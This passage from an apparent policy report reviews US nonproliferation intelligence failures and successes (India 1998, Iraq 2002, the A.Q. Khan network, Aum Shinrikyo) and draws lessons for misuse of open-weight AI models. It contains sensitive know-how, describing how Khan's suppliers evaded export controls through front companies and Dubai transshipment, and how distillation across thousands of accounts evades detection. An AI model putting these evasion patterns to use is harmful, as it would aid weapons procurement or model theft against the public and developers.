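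In 1998, for example, the United States helped move five kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Georgia, in the Caucasus, to the United Kingdom. This was less than 1% of the amount Project Sapphire had removed from Kazakhstan, yet officials took a long time to plan the move and struggled to fund it.

Equipment was another weak point. New technology took an average of ten years to get from research into use. Several agencies had paid for biological sensors, but in most cases no military or civilian user was willing to use them.

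The commission's main proposal was a National Director for Combating Proliferation in the White House. This director would lead a council of senior officials from the agencies, oversee a common strategy and take part in a yearly review of spending. The CIA's director would write one intelligence plan covering collection and analysis across all agencies. The commission also wanted intelligence officers to identify the most important people and companies in the weapons technology trade, and export controls to focus on suspicious buyers.

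Clinton asked for advice on the report within 60 days but never created the post. Congress created a similar one in 2007, but President George W. Bush left it empty. Even if Clinton had created the post, the director would have ranked only as a deputy assistant to the president and might have been too junior to overrule the Pentagon on its own budget.

### India's tests in 1998

On 11 May 1998, India set off three nuclear devices under the Rajasthan desert, and two days later it set off two more. American officials learned of the first tests from India's announcement. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, asked a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, to find out why US intelligence agencies had given no warning.

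The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which had come to power in March, had promised in its manifesto to arm India with nuclear weapons. Jeremiah found that analysts had not taken this seriously enough. They assumed that Indian leaders would reason as American politicians would and decide that a test was not worth the economic sanctions that would follow. Intelligence officers call this mistake mirror-imaging. Indian officials had also given American diplomats reassuring answers, which made the assumption easier to keep.

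An assumption like this affects collection as well as analysis. An agency that expects no test has little reason to prioritise the test site when it assigns satellites and photo analysts, so it will find little evidence of a test.

Indian engineers had also learned what American satellites could see, so they knew what to hide. In late 1995, the satellites had spotted preparations at the same site, and the US ambassador used the photographs to press India to stop. India held off for more than two years. In 1998, its engineers did much of the work at night and put equipment back in its usual place before morning.

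Jeremiah recommended that the agencies bring in outside experts to challenge their assumptions, particularly after a change of government abroad. The agencies also needed more analysts to keep up with what the satellites collected. The Nonproliferation Center had existed for almost seven years by then, but having analysts and case officers work side by side does not correct an assumption they share.

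A warning might not have prevented the tests, because the government that carried them out, unlike the one that backed down in 1995, had campaigned on a promise to build nuclear weapons.

### Iraq in 2002

In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of assessment, the agencies jointly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and had restarted its nuclear programme. American-led forces invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country, found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. Analysts had expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme, but the WMD Commission notes that the searchers found no direct evidence of military work on such weapons after 1996.

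President Bush appointed the commission in 2004, and it traced the main conclusions back to their evidence:

- **Biological weapons.** The judgement rested largely on one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described laboratories on trucks. CIA officers had not questioned him before the war, and he had invented the story.
- **Nuclear weapons.** CIA analysts relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they took for centrifuge parts. Experts at the Energy Department thought the tubes better suited to artillery rockets that Iraq already made, and they were right.
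- **Chemical weapons.** Analysts kept seeing tanker trucks of a type they associated with chemical weapons, and concluded that activity was rising. They did not realize that satellites had begun to photograph the sites more often.

The failures happened partly because analysts treated weak, related reports as if they confirmed one another. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a secret programme exists, and then receives three reports, each three times as likely to appear if the programme exists as if it does not. If the reports are independent, the odds rise to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. If all three repeat one defector's account, the odds rise only to 3 to 1, or 75%. If the defector made up the account, the odds stay even, at 50%.

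The agencies had underestimated Saddam Hussein's weapons programme before 1991, so analysts later expected to find weapons and took a lack of evidence as a sign of skilful hiding. Under that reasoning, no inspection could have persuaded them that the programme did not exist. The commission found no sign that political leaders had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, but it had no mandate to examine how those leaders used the intelligence.

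Specialization did not prevent the error and may have contributed to it. In 2001 the CIA merged the Nonproliferation Center into a larger weapons centre, WINPAC, whose analysts became the leading supporters of the centrifuge theory. People whose job is to find secret weapons programmes may be slower than others to accept that a country has none.

The agencies made the opposite mistake in Afghanistan. They suspected that al-Qaeda wanted biological weapons but did not know how ambitious its programme was. The WMD Commission concluded that they could have learned much from public and government sources.

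### A smaller centre above the agencies

The commission's chapter on proliferation gave the most space to biological weapons, the mass-casualty threat for which it thought the agencies were least prepared. Anthrax attacks in the United States had killed five people in 2001. The attacker could have made the anthrax for less than $2,500, and the clean-up cost more than $1 billion. A senior official in the CIA's Counterproliferation Division said the agencies had learned nothing new about the threat in five years, and predicted that "five years from now we will know even less."

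Analysts lacked experts on biological weapons to consult. Thousands of Americans knew how to run a nuclear programme, but the United States had closed its last offensive biological programme 35 years earlier. Responsibility was also split within the CIA's spying branch, where one unit followed bioterrorism, another followed most government programmes, and regional divisions followed the rest.

The WMD Commission proposed a paid panel of leading biologists, and part-time government service for scientists and health professionals. It also wanted to use regulation to gather information. Companies that handled dangerous germs would meet security standards and send the government data about their facilities, and those that cooperated would get faster customs clearance. Knowing more about legitimate laboratories would help intelligence officers notice unusual ones.

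To coordinate this work, the commission wanted a National Counterproliferation Center with fewer than 100 staff, including a deputy responsible only for biological weapons. Congress had already ordered such a centre in a law of December 2004. It opened on 21 November 2005, according to *History of NCPC*, and began with fewer than 75 officers. It reported to the director of national intelligence, a post Congress had just created to oversee all the agencies. This addressed the old complaint that the CIA dominated the work. However, the centre directed other people's collection and analysis, and case officers stayed in their own agencies. It therefore gave up the original idea of putting analysts and case officers in one unit.

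Congress later changed the Center's duties twice, according to the legal history in Counsel Stack's *National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center*. In March 2022, it added "Biosecurity" to the Center's name and gave it the lead on intelligence about foreign biological threats. In December 2024, it removed the Center's duty to analyse intelligence and left it to integrate what others produced.

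### The end of the Center

A year later, on 18 December 2025, a new law ordered the Center to close. The text from the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025) gives the director of national intelligence 180 days to close it, which set a deadline of 16 June 2026.

The duty passed to the director but was weakened from a centre to "prevent and halt" the spread of weapons of mass destruction to a requirement that the director "support efforts to" do so. The director must still lead intelligence work on biological threats and appoint an official to oversee both tasks. Congress also removed the requirement for a "primary organization" to bring this intelligence together and repealed the director's general power to set up new intelligence centres.

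Congress gave no specific reason for closing the Center. The provision is in a part of the law called the Intelligence Community Efficiency and Effectiveness Act, which also orders a new staffing plan for the director's office. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, had announced a plan to cut that office by more than 40% and absorb several of its centres, including this one.

Senators first proposed keeping the Center and moving it to the CIA in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Their bill would also have let the director set up temporary task forces and required them to hand unfinished work to a permanent agency after 540 days. The efficiency title that Congress passed includes neither proposal.

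The effect of the closure depends largely on whether the specialists stayed. The law required the director to report to Congress within 90 days on how many of the Center's staff had stayed in the office, moved to another agency or left intelligence work.

### What the reorganizations achieved

Outsiders can judge only part of this record, because intelligence agencies rarely publicize successful operations. In one success that did become public, CIA case officers worked with British intelligence to infiltrate A.Q. Khan's supply network.

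Sokolski argued that good proliferation intelligence should show policymakers where they have a chance to act. When Argentina was developing its Condor 2 missile, knowing which military officers secretly opposed the project was at least as important as knowing its technical details. In 1991, Taiwan's leaders decided after much argument not to build a space rocket. American officials who wanted that result needed to know who was on each side and what they were willing to give up. Sokolski thought the United States could have helped opponents of such programmes more if it had collected more information about them.

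Intelligence about India and Iraq had very different effects on policy, which depended on more than its accuracy.

| Case | What the agencies had | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1989 | Accurate reports of secret nuclear purchases | Senior officials dismissed them |
| India, 1995 | Accurate photographs of test preparations | US pressure helped delay a test for more than two years |
| India, 1998 | No warning | The United States could respond only after the tests |
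| Iraq, 2002 | A false judgement of active programmes | The government used it to argue for war |

The information was good in both 1989 and 1995, but policymakers wanted to act on it only in 1995. A new intelligence centre could have delivered the 1989 warning to more senior people, but it could not have made them less interested in using Iraq against Iran.

Reorganization probably improved everyday contact between agencies, but it was less successful at putting somebody in charge. The Deutch Commission complained of divided authority eight years after the Nonproliferation Center opened, and the problem persisted after the next centre was created. In 2008, the deputy national security adviser for counterterrorism said that terrorism with weapons of mass destruction took up only about 15% of the job. The worst errors of 1998 and 2002 came instead from assumptions that people in several agencies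 shared. Closer coordination can spread such assumptions as easily as good information.

### Who has the task for AI

No American agency has clear responsibility for finding people who misuse a downloaded AI model. CAISI tests what models can do. The FBI can investigate an attack, or a plot it learns about. The December 2025 law requires the National Security Agency to publish guidance on defending AI technology from theft by hostile states. The law also covers intelligence agencies' own use of AI models and requires those agencies to remove DeepSeek's application from their systems.

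On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. He had met the leaders of the largest American AI companies the week before (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It will consult groups including AI companies, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump said the force would keep the United States ahead in AI and protect American lives, but he did not say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

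Clayton therefore holds the old Center's duty on weapons proliferation as well as a leading role on AI. Having both could be useful if, for example, a published model turned out to help with biological weapons. But the force's two aims may conflict, because an official trying to keep American companies ahead has a reason to play down the dangers of their products. Clayton's office may also have fewer specialists. In May 2026, the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) published a bill that would abolish more of the office's centres and councils.

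A joint team of testers, analysts and investigators could help. Suppose CAISI's testers found that a new open-weight model nearly always attacked networks with the same techniques in the same order. Analysts could turn that pattern into a list of warning signs for cloud companies and network defenders, and investigators could follow up any matches.

Combining sources would also reduce false alarms. Suppose a million people rent servers to run open-weight models, and ten of them are planning an attack. If a warning sign appears in nine of the ten plotters and 1% of everyone else, the team would flag about 10,000 innocent people. Flagging only those who also show a second, independent sign of the same quality would cut that number to about 100 and still catch about eight of the plotters. The second sign would add little if both came from the same behaviour, such as asking the model about power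 stations. The team would therefore gain most from combining different kinds of evidence, such as server records, purchases and tips from informants.

A full merger would make some developers less willing to give CAISI the early access to their models that it depends on, because its testers would be working alongside intelligence officers. Most people running downloaded models in the United States will be breaking no law, and the CIA has no police powers, so the investigators would have to come mainly from the FBI and follow the legal limits on searches and surveillance. Lending staff to a joint team for a few months at a time could provide much of the benefit of a merger while leaving CAISI in the Commerce Department.

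The team would need to decide which abilities to watch, and part of Rowen's test would work well for this. A model's ability to attack a common industrial controller deserves attention while most of those controllers have no defence against such attacks, but much less once their owners have fixed them. A list based on training compute or on the newest models would miss that change.

It would also need protection against the errors of 1998 and 2002. If nobody has yet caught a small group using an open-weight model for a major attack, analysts could wrongly conclude that no group is planning one. Analysts could also wrongly conclude that an extremist group has a plot under way because it downloaded a model that scores well at hacking. One inexpensive precaution would be a panel of outsiders who see the same evidence and argue against the team's conclusion. Jeremiah recommended this kind of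 outside challenge four years before the agencies wrote their estimate on Iraq.

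## The A.Q. Khan network: private suppliers and the response to them

US intelligence agencies did better against a private nuclear supplier than they had over India and Iraq. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment laboratory, sold nuclear equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya between 1987 and 2003, with the help of companies on three continents. American and British spies infiltrated the network, and governments broke it up in 2003 and 2004, about 16 years after it began exporting.

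### From buyer to seller

In 1972 Khan, a metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm. The firm was a subcontractor of Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at very high speed. Khan copied designs there and took them to Pakistan in December 1975. The Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005) reports that he soon had an unlimited budget and no official oversight. Pakistan could not make most of the parts, so Khan bought them abroad, at first through Pakistani embassies in Europe and from companies connected with Urenco.

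The same contacts later helped Khan sell. Clary (2005), in *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications*, traces the supply business to part of Pakistan's purchasing network of the 1970s and 1980s. Pakistan replaced its first centrifuges with a better model, which left Khan with surplus machines and drawings that other countries wanted. His European suppliers had a strong reason to stay with him, because exports paid them much more than Pakistan's own orders had, according to a dossier quoted by the Independent Institute.

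By the late 1990s, a customer could get almost everything from this one source, including technical support. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION*, Khan's laboratory reportedly printed colour brochures to hand out at arms fairs. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, turned his computer company in Dubai into the network's base. Khan dealt with members individually, and the main members never all met in one place.

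It is still unclear how much Pakistan's government knew. Dawn reports Clary's argument that Khan mostly traded without its permission, because the state had too much to lose and too little to gain. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, note that many experts doubt Khan's claim to have acted alone. They consider the North Korean deal the one that officials are most likely to have known about or approved.

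### What the customers received

| Customer | Main period | What it is known or believed to have received |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1987 to 1996 | Drawings and sample centrifuges, then two containers of used machines and drawings of a newer model |
| North Korea | Around 2000 | About two dozen centrifuges and some measuring equipment |
| Libya | 1997 to 2003 | More than 200 older centrifuges, many parts for a much larger plant, machine tools and weapon design documents |

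Tahir told Malaysian police that the Iranians paid about $3 million for the two containers, in cash, which arrived in two briefcases.

Libya placed a far larger order, for 10,000 centrifuges. Each had roughly 100 different components, so the network had to make or buy about a million parts. The CIA believed the price was $100 million. When American officials mentioned this figure, the Libyans replied that they had thought it was $200 million, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023).

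Some governments turned Khan down. In October 1990 an intermediary offered Iraq designs and said that a company Khan owned in Dubai could buy whatever else was needed. Iraqi officials suspected a trap and asked for a sample. The Gulf War began three months later, and they said the sample never arrived. Khan's speech in Damascus in 1997 got a cold reception.

Experts disagree about how much the customers gained. Albright and Hinderstein think Iran and Libya would have been severely hindered without Khan. But RUSI points out that some of the goods were so poor that Khan had to replace them, and that much of Libya's equipment barely left its packing crates. Libya had bought the machines but lacked the engineers to run them. Iran made much better use of what it received and has since developed at least ten centrifuge models, though it also bought a lot of technology through its own agents.

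### How the parts got past export controls

Countries that make nuclear equipment coordinate their export rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Its members agree on lists of sensitive goods and require a licence to export them. For each licence, officials usually look at one item, its stated buyer and its stated use. Khan's network gave them little reason to object to any of these.

Libya planned a workshop to make its own centrifuge parts, and most of the machine tools and furnaces for it came from or through Europe, especially Spain and Italy. Some were not on the control lists but were still good enough because the network also supplied detailed manufacturing instructions.

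Other parts came from countries not regarded as nuclear suppliers. Malaysia was outside the NSG but had good engineering firms. Dawn reported that one of them, Scomi Precision Engineering, admitted making centrifuge parts but said it believed they were for the oil and gas industry. Albright and Hinderstein found that many suppliers did not know what they were making and some had little reason to ask.

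The network shipped goods from its suppliers to its customers through Dubai. The free trade zone there imposed few meaningful checks, so the network could receive goods under false end-user documents, repack them and send them on. Most of what inspectors later found in Libya had passed through Dubai, some of it more than once.

Joining the NSG did not solve the problem either. Turkey and South Africa were both members, but neither enforced its laws well enough to stop local companies from making parts for Khan. Membership even helped those companies buy from other member countries with almost no checks on the final use.

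In May 2004 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that every member should have a "catch-all" rule, which lets officials block the export of an unlisted item if they think it may be for a nuclear weapons programme. The rule covers ordinary machine tools, but it works only if someone has given officials a reason to suspect the buyer.

### The argument over waiting

Western agencies had such reasons long before they acted. In 1989 the CIA received reports that Khan was sending centrifuge designs and parts to Iran. Robert Einhorn, who joined the State Department's nonproliferation bureau in 1991, told the Los Angeles Times that officials knew Khan travelled a lot but assumed he was buying. In late 1998 the agencies found evidence of a nuclear trade with North Korea, and in January 1999 an American official asked Pakistan's prime minister to stop it. The prime minister denied that it existed.

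In April 2000 intelligence agencies learned that Khan was supplying a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. By September they knew that the network was mass-producing parts. In March 2002 they concluded that it had moved its base to Dubai and had factories in Malaysia. They did not act against it until the autumn of 2003.

Einhorn said that the United States could have stopped the network "as we knew it" at any time, but that officials decided to learn more first so they could destroy all of it. Closing one workshop in 2000 might have sent the other suppliers into hiding. The CIA and the National Security Agency also worried about exposing informants and expensive eavesdropping systems. John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, thought the result justified the patience and called the case a textbook example of government doing things right.

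George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace could not see what waiting had gained, given what Iran had received in the meantime. Libya got its weapon documents in late 2001 or early 2002, at least 18 months after the agencies had identified it as a likely customer. Members of the network realized they were under surveillance, and from the summer of 2002 they shredded papers and deleted emails, so investigators still cannot be sure they know all the customers.

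Some of the delay came from Washington's need for Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan in the 1980s and against al-Qaeda after September 2001, rather than from intelligence gathering. It is unclear how hard American officials pressed Pakistan. The State Department said it had shared information for years, while President Musharraf said he received no evidence until October 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*.

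The case for waiting is stronger for machinery than for documents. Governments eventually recovered Libya's centrifuges, so letting some of them arrive did little harm, but governments could not be sure of recovering every copy of a drawing. Action in 2000 would have come too late to stop most of the known deliveries to Iran, but it could have stopped the sale of the documents to Libya.

### The seizure of the BBC China

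In August 2003 British intelligence received a tip that a shipment was about to leave the Malaysian factory for Libya. Satellites followed it to Dubai, where the network relabelled it "used machinery" and loaded it onto the BBC China, a German-owned ship, according to Frontline World. On 4 October the ship made an unplanned stop at Taranto, in southern Italy. American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of five containers to unload, and US military trucks took the containers, which held thousands of centrifuge parts, to a guarded warehouse.

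The search missed other centrifuge parts on the same ship, which were made in Turkey and went on to Libya. The spies who had got into the Malaysian factory evidently knew less about the Turkish suppliers.

The seizure gave the United States and Britain evidence they could show others without revealing their sources. On 10 November, CIA and MI6 officers asked Malaysia's Special Branch for help, according to the Royal Malaysian Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004). Libya had been discussing its weapons with both agencies since the spring and wanted an end to economic sanctions. On 19 December it announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American officials thought the seizure had finally persuaded Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, though the talks and his wish for better relations predated it. Teams then removed or dismantled about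 500 tons of nuclear equipment.

Khan confessed on television on 4 February 2004 and received an immediate pardon, but remained under house arrest. Pakistan did not let foreign investigators question him. Court cases against his partners moved slowly. American RadioWorks reports that a German supplier faced a retrial and that Swiss authorities dropped part of their case against three engineers from one family. By 2005, European officials had found signs that parts of the network were buying for Pakistan again.

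### Who deserves credit for the seizure

In May 2003, five months before the seizure, President Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), in which countries agree to help one another stop shipments of weapons and related goods. The Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance* notes that members call it "an activity not an organization". It has no headquarters and gives no country any new legal power. Members practise interceptions together, share information and review their own laws. The United States has also signed agreements with Panama, Liberia and other countries that register many ships, so that it can get permission to board those ships more quickly. The PSI began with 11 states, and 105 had endorsed it by the time of a speech in the New Paradigms Forum's *Nonproliferation with Attitude*.

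Bush administration officials repeatedly presented the BBC China interdiction as the PSI's great success. Boese (2005), in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*, asked people who had been involved. Wolf said the operation was separate from the PSI and came out of earlier work on Khan's network. A foreign official called it "in the spirit of PSI". Condoleezza Rice gave the PSI direct credit in February 2004, when she was national security adviser. By the end of May 2005, as secretary of state, she described the PSI only as a "framework for action".

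Wolf's account is more convincing. He was the responsible official at the time and had no obvious reason to play down a programme he supported. The agencies had been tracking the network for years, and Germany had intercepted such shipments before the PSI existed. Even so, the specialists Albright and Hinderstein credit the PSI with the seizure, as does the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*.

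The PSI's other results are hard to check. According to Arms Control Today (2006), Robert Joseph, a senior State Department official, said in July 2006 that it had helped to stop more than 30 shipments, but he singled out only the BBC China as an example. In *Putting PSI into Perspective*, Cirincione and Williams (2005) fairly described the PSI as a good programme that its supporters had oversold.

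Boarding agreements are useful only if someone knows which ship to board. The WMD Commission found in *The Changing Proliferation Threat and the Intelligence Response* that US agencies were poorly equipped to supply this information quickly. A report that took weeks to finish would come too late to intercept a ship. The commission wanted customs databases linked to intelligence, a permanent joint team to plan interceptions, and Treasury powers to freeze the assets of people who finance proliferation.

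### Resolution 1540

Khan had used countries with weak laws, and a voluntary group could not make those countries strengthen their laws. In April 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member. States must not help non-state actors, such as companies and terrorist groups, obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also make such activity a crime, secure sensitive materials and maintain effective export controls.

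By March 2026, 185 states had sent the Council's 1540 committee an initial report on their laws (Security Council Report, 2026). Eight had not, and 156 had named an official as a point of contact (United Nations, 2025). The committee's chair told the Council in August 2025 that full implementation "remains a long-term task", the United Nations reported. The next comprehensive review is due by December 2027.

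These numbers show participation but are weak evidence of enforcement. A country can report a good law that no customs officer applies, as was roughly the case in Turkey and South Africa when their companies worked for Khan. The average also matters less than the weakest controls, since most of Khan's trade with Libya went through one permissive port. The committee helps countries write voluntary action plans, and many need that help, but the resolution sets no automatic penalty for a government that does nothing.

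### Intermediaries in AI

Someone who wants to misuse an AI model may also depend on companies that don't know what they are helping with. The most important are chip resellers, cloud providers, sites that host model files, and developers that sell access to closed models.

Like Khan's suppliers, chip resellers sell physical goods that a buyer can order through a front company and send on from a third country. A reseller can ask who owns the buyer and where the chips will go, and an inspector can later check that they are there. Such checks are practical for thousands of chips bound for one data centre, but much less so for the twenty or so needed to run Kimi K3.

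Hosting sites have less control. They can require an account before a download and take down altered models whose makers advertise that the refusals have been removed. This would slow casual users, but anyone who already has the file can upload it somewhere else.

A developer of a closed model may unknowingly supply a rival through distillation, in which the rival trains its own model on the closed model's answers. A company that wanted ten million answers could open 10,000 accounts and collect 1,000 from each, at 20 a day for 50 days. Each account would look like an ordinary customer's, just as each of Khan's orders looked like ordinary engineering work. To notice the scheme, the developer has to connect the accounts, for instance through shared payment details or very similar questions. Governments drew up rules on distillation and overseas data centres in 2026, but the developer will usually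 see the evidence of distillation first.

### Checking who rents the computers

Cloud providers are the most promising place to check customers, because a model as large as Kimi K3 needs data-centre hardware that few small groups own. Banks already have to establish who their customers are, and cloud providers could similarly verify a customer's identity and real owner, compare them with sanctions lists, ask about the purpose of large orders, and keep records for investigators.

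The US Commerce Department proposed a version of this in January 2024. The rule would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Companies would not have had to report American customers, or foreign customers who only rented servers to run a model that someone else had published.

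Anthropic's ban on the group misusing Claude Code and Ansari's grading of commercial controls suggest that providers' checks can catch some misuse. But Anthropic could read the group's requests to its model, whereas a company that rents out bare servers normally sees only the bill, the running time and the amount of network traffic.

The main objection is that an identity check does not show whom a customer is working for or why. Scomi was a real company with a real address and would have passed one easily, but the check would not have revealed who had ordered the parts or what they were for. A small software company renting twenty chips to run Kimi K3 would not stand out either. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, it would pay about $1,440 a day. A provider could learn more by inspecting its customers' work, but hospitals, law firms and rival AI companies rent servers on the understanding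 that it won't.

Customers can also avoid checks by going abroad. If American providers check their customers and providers in another country don't, people can rent computing there instead, much as Khan's network moved goods through Dubai. An international duty like Resolution 1540 would reduce this problem, though the resolution's record suggests that good enforcement would take decades. Checks also cost money, which is harder on small providers than on large ones, and they expose journalists and dissidents who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

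It still seems worthwhile to require checks on customers who rent enough hardware to run the most capable open-weight models. One copy of such a model needs its chips close together on fast connections, so a customer cannot easily spread it over many providers the way a company harvesting a model's answers can spread its questions over many accounts. The records would help police after an attack, and knowing they would leave records would deter some attackers. The checks will become less useful as equally capable models become small enough to run on a home computer.

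### Why nobody can intercept a download

The seizure at Taranto worked because the goods were physical. The factory needed months to make them, they travelled by a known route, and officials had up to two months between the tip and the ship's arrival in Italy. Once officials had unloaded the containers, Libya did not have those parts and could not quickly replace them.

A public download offers no such opportunity. Kimi K3 is 2.8 terabytes, which takes a little over six hours to download at one gigabit per second. The connection is normally encrypted, and thousands of other people, most of them breaking no law, may be downloading the same file. If authorities blocked one transfer, the user could start again from another site. Authorities could still intercept a shipment of chips, or equipment for a laboratory that someone was setting up with the model's help.

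Information was the hardest thing to recover from Khan's network. Albright and Hinderstein thought the key to the network's success was a library of centrifuge designs and manufacturing manuals, and warned that hidden copies could become the core of another network. Anyone who found those files would still have needed specialized parts and skilled engineers to build a working centrifuge, whereas someone with a copy of a capable AI model needs only enough computing power to run it.

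## Aum Shinrikyo: a small group that intelligence services missed

American and British spies watched A.Q. Khan's suppliers for years before governments broke up the network. By contrast, American intelligence agencies knew almost nothing about Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, until its members released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Aum had also spent about five years trying to make biological weapons but failed, partly because its staff lacked practical laboratory skill. Researchers have begun to test whether AI models can make up for a lack of that skill.

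### A religion with a billion dollars

Shoko Asahara, a yoga teacher, founded Aum in 1987. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), it grew to 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide, most of them in Russia, and had more than $1 billion in assets. Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo* (1999) gives a lower range of 20,000 to 40,000 members. Aum raised its money through donations, expensive courses, computer shops, restaurants and extortion.

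Far fewer people took part in the violence. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek counts roughly a dozen leaders who personally carried out murders and attacks. Ordinary members helped staff the weapons facilities, often without knowing what the facilities were for.

Most of the growth came after August 1989, when Tokyo's government recognized Aum as a religious corporation. The group was then worth about $4 million. Recognition brought large tax breaks, and Japanese law barred officials from investigating a recognized group's "religious activities or doctrine". Parliament had passed that law in 1947 because the imperial government had mistreated religious groups. Police could still investigate crimes, but Japanese officials and experts told the Senate subcommittee's staff that this was very difficult in practice.

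Within months of recognition, Aum members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for families opposed to the group, along with his wife and baby son. In February 1990, Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament and lost badly. Many accounts date Aum's turn to mass violence to this defeat.

### The attacks in Matsumoto and Tokyo

On 27 June 1994, Aum members released sarin from a truck in the city of Matsumoto, near a dormitory where three judges lived. The judges were hearing a land dispute that Aum expected to lose. The attack killed eight people and injured about 660, according to *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors* (Sugiyama, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2020).

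On 20 March 1995, Aum members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains heading for the station that serves the main ministries and the national police headquarters. Tokyo police counted 13 deaths and 6,226 reports of injury, though later counts give 14 deaths. Most of the injuries were mild, but *Deliberate chemical attack* (Byers, 2014) lists 54 people as severely injured and 980 as moderately affected.

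Some of the harm lasted for years. Sugiyama's team analysed questionnaires that 747 survivors completed between five and fourteen years after the attack. Most still reported eye problems, and 35% showed signs of post-traumatic stress. The respondents were 12% of all survivors and had chosen to attend health checks, so the rates may be lower among the rest.

Aum had built a factory meant to produce thousands of kilograms of sarin a year, Olson writes, but an accident had shut it down the summer before the attack. The group attacked in haste because it had learned that police were about to raid its buildings.

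### Why the biological weapons failed

The most detailed evidence on the biological programme comes from former leaders of the group, some of them on death row. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) reports interviews with them from a study led by former US navy secretary Richard Danzig at the Center for a New American Security.

Aum released what it hoped were biological weapons several times in the early 1990s, and investigators have found no victims. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's study, thinks the group probably never had an organism that could do serious harm. Even with one, the group would probably have failed to produce it or spread it effectively.

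Aum had plenty of money, and the head of its biological work had studied virology at doctoral level. But he had little experience with bacteria, which need different handling. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when the study came out, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Researchers call this skill tacit knowledge, and people usually learn it by working beside someone who has it. Danzig thought a trained chemist could get further by following written instructions, and Aum could buy the equipment for its chemical work on the open market.

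Poor organization made the lack of skill worse. Senior members ran the weapons projects and exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. Most of the scientists and engineers Aum recruited were young and inexperienced. The work also stopped and started. In the autumn of 1990, police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The group concluded that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police did not know existed.

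Bleek concludes that biological terrorism is harder than public discussion often suggests, but that Aum's blunders contributed as much to its failure as the difficulty of the science. A more competent group might therefore succeed where Aum failed. Aum kept returning to biological weapons after repeated failures, and it was encouraged by going unpunished for its early crimes.

### Warnings in three countries

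In the summer of 1993, residents near Aum's Tokyo headquarters complained of foul smells and then a mist from the roof. Local officials received 118 complaints on 1 July alone. Aum refused to let them inside, so they collected a sample of the fluid from outside the building and refrigerated it. Nobody tested the sample for microbes until 1999, according to *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004). It contained a type of anthrax bacteria that does not normally make people ill.

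That September, Asahara flew to Australia with 24 followers and so much baggage that customs officers searched the whole party. They found hazardous chemicals, some in containers marked as hand soap. A court fined two members about $1,750 each, and immigration officials later refused Asahara another visa. Aum bought replacement chemicals locally for cash. The Senate subcommittee's staff reported that in 1995, after the Tokyo attack, police found traces of sarin near dead sheep on a remote farm the group had owned.

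Aum also had an office in New York, which tried to buy laser equipment and scientific software. Lewthwaite's *Gas Attack On U.S. Just A Matter Of Time* reports that most of its attempts to buy from American companies failed because the sellers grew suspicious. For example, Zygo, an optical instrument maker, questioned an order and contacted export officials, and the sale fell through. The export rules were little help because they restricted sales to particular countries, such as Iran and Libya, and Aum was buying from Japan. "They weren't on our radar screen," a senior US law enforcement official told the Senate investigators.

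Japanese police came much closer to stopping the group. After the Matsumoto attack, local officers at first focused on a resident of the area. By August 1994, they had learned that an Aum affiliate had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin. On 16 November, 124 days before the subway attack, the national police laboratory confirmed traces of sarin in soil near an Aum site in Yamanashi, west of Tokyo.

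Takashi Kakimi, who oversaw the investigation, published a book about the delay in 2025. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of the book, says that only three prefectural police forces had jurisdiction over Aum's known crimes. Tokyo's police had the staff and equipment for a large raid, but could not join the case until Aum abducted a man in the capital in February 1995. Senior officials had met on 15 December and decided after an hour that a search was premature, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to 'go on the offensive'* (2025). They eventually planned the raid for 22 March, but the attack came two days before that. Six Tokyo police officers were Aum followers, so the group may have had inside information.

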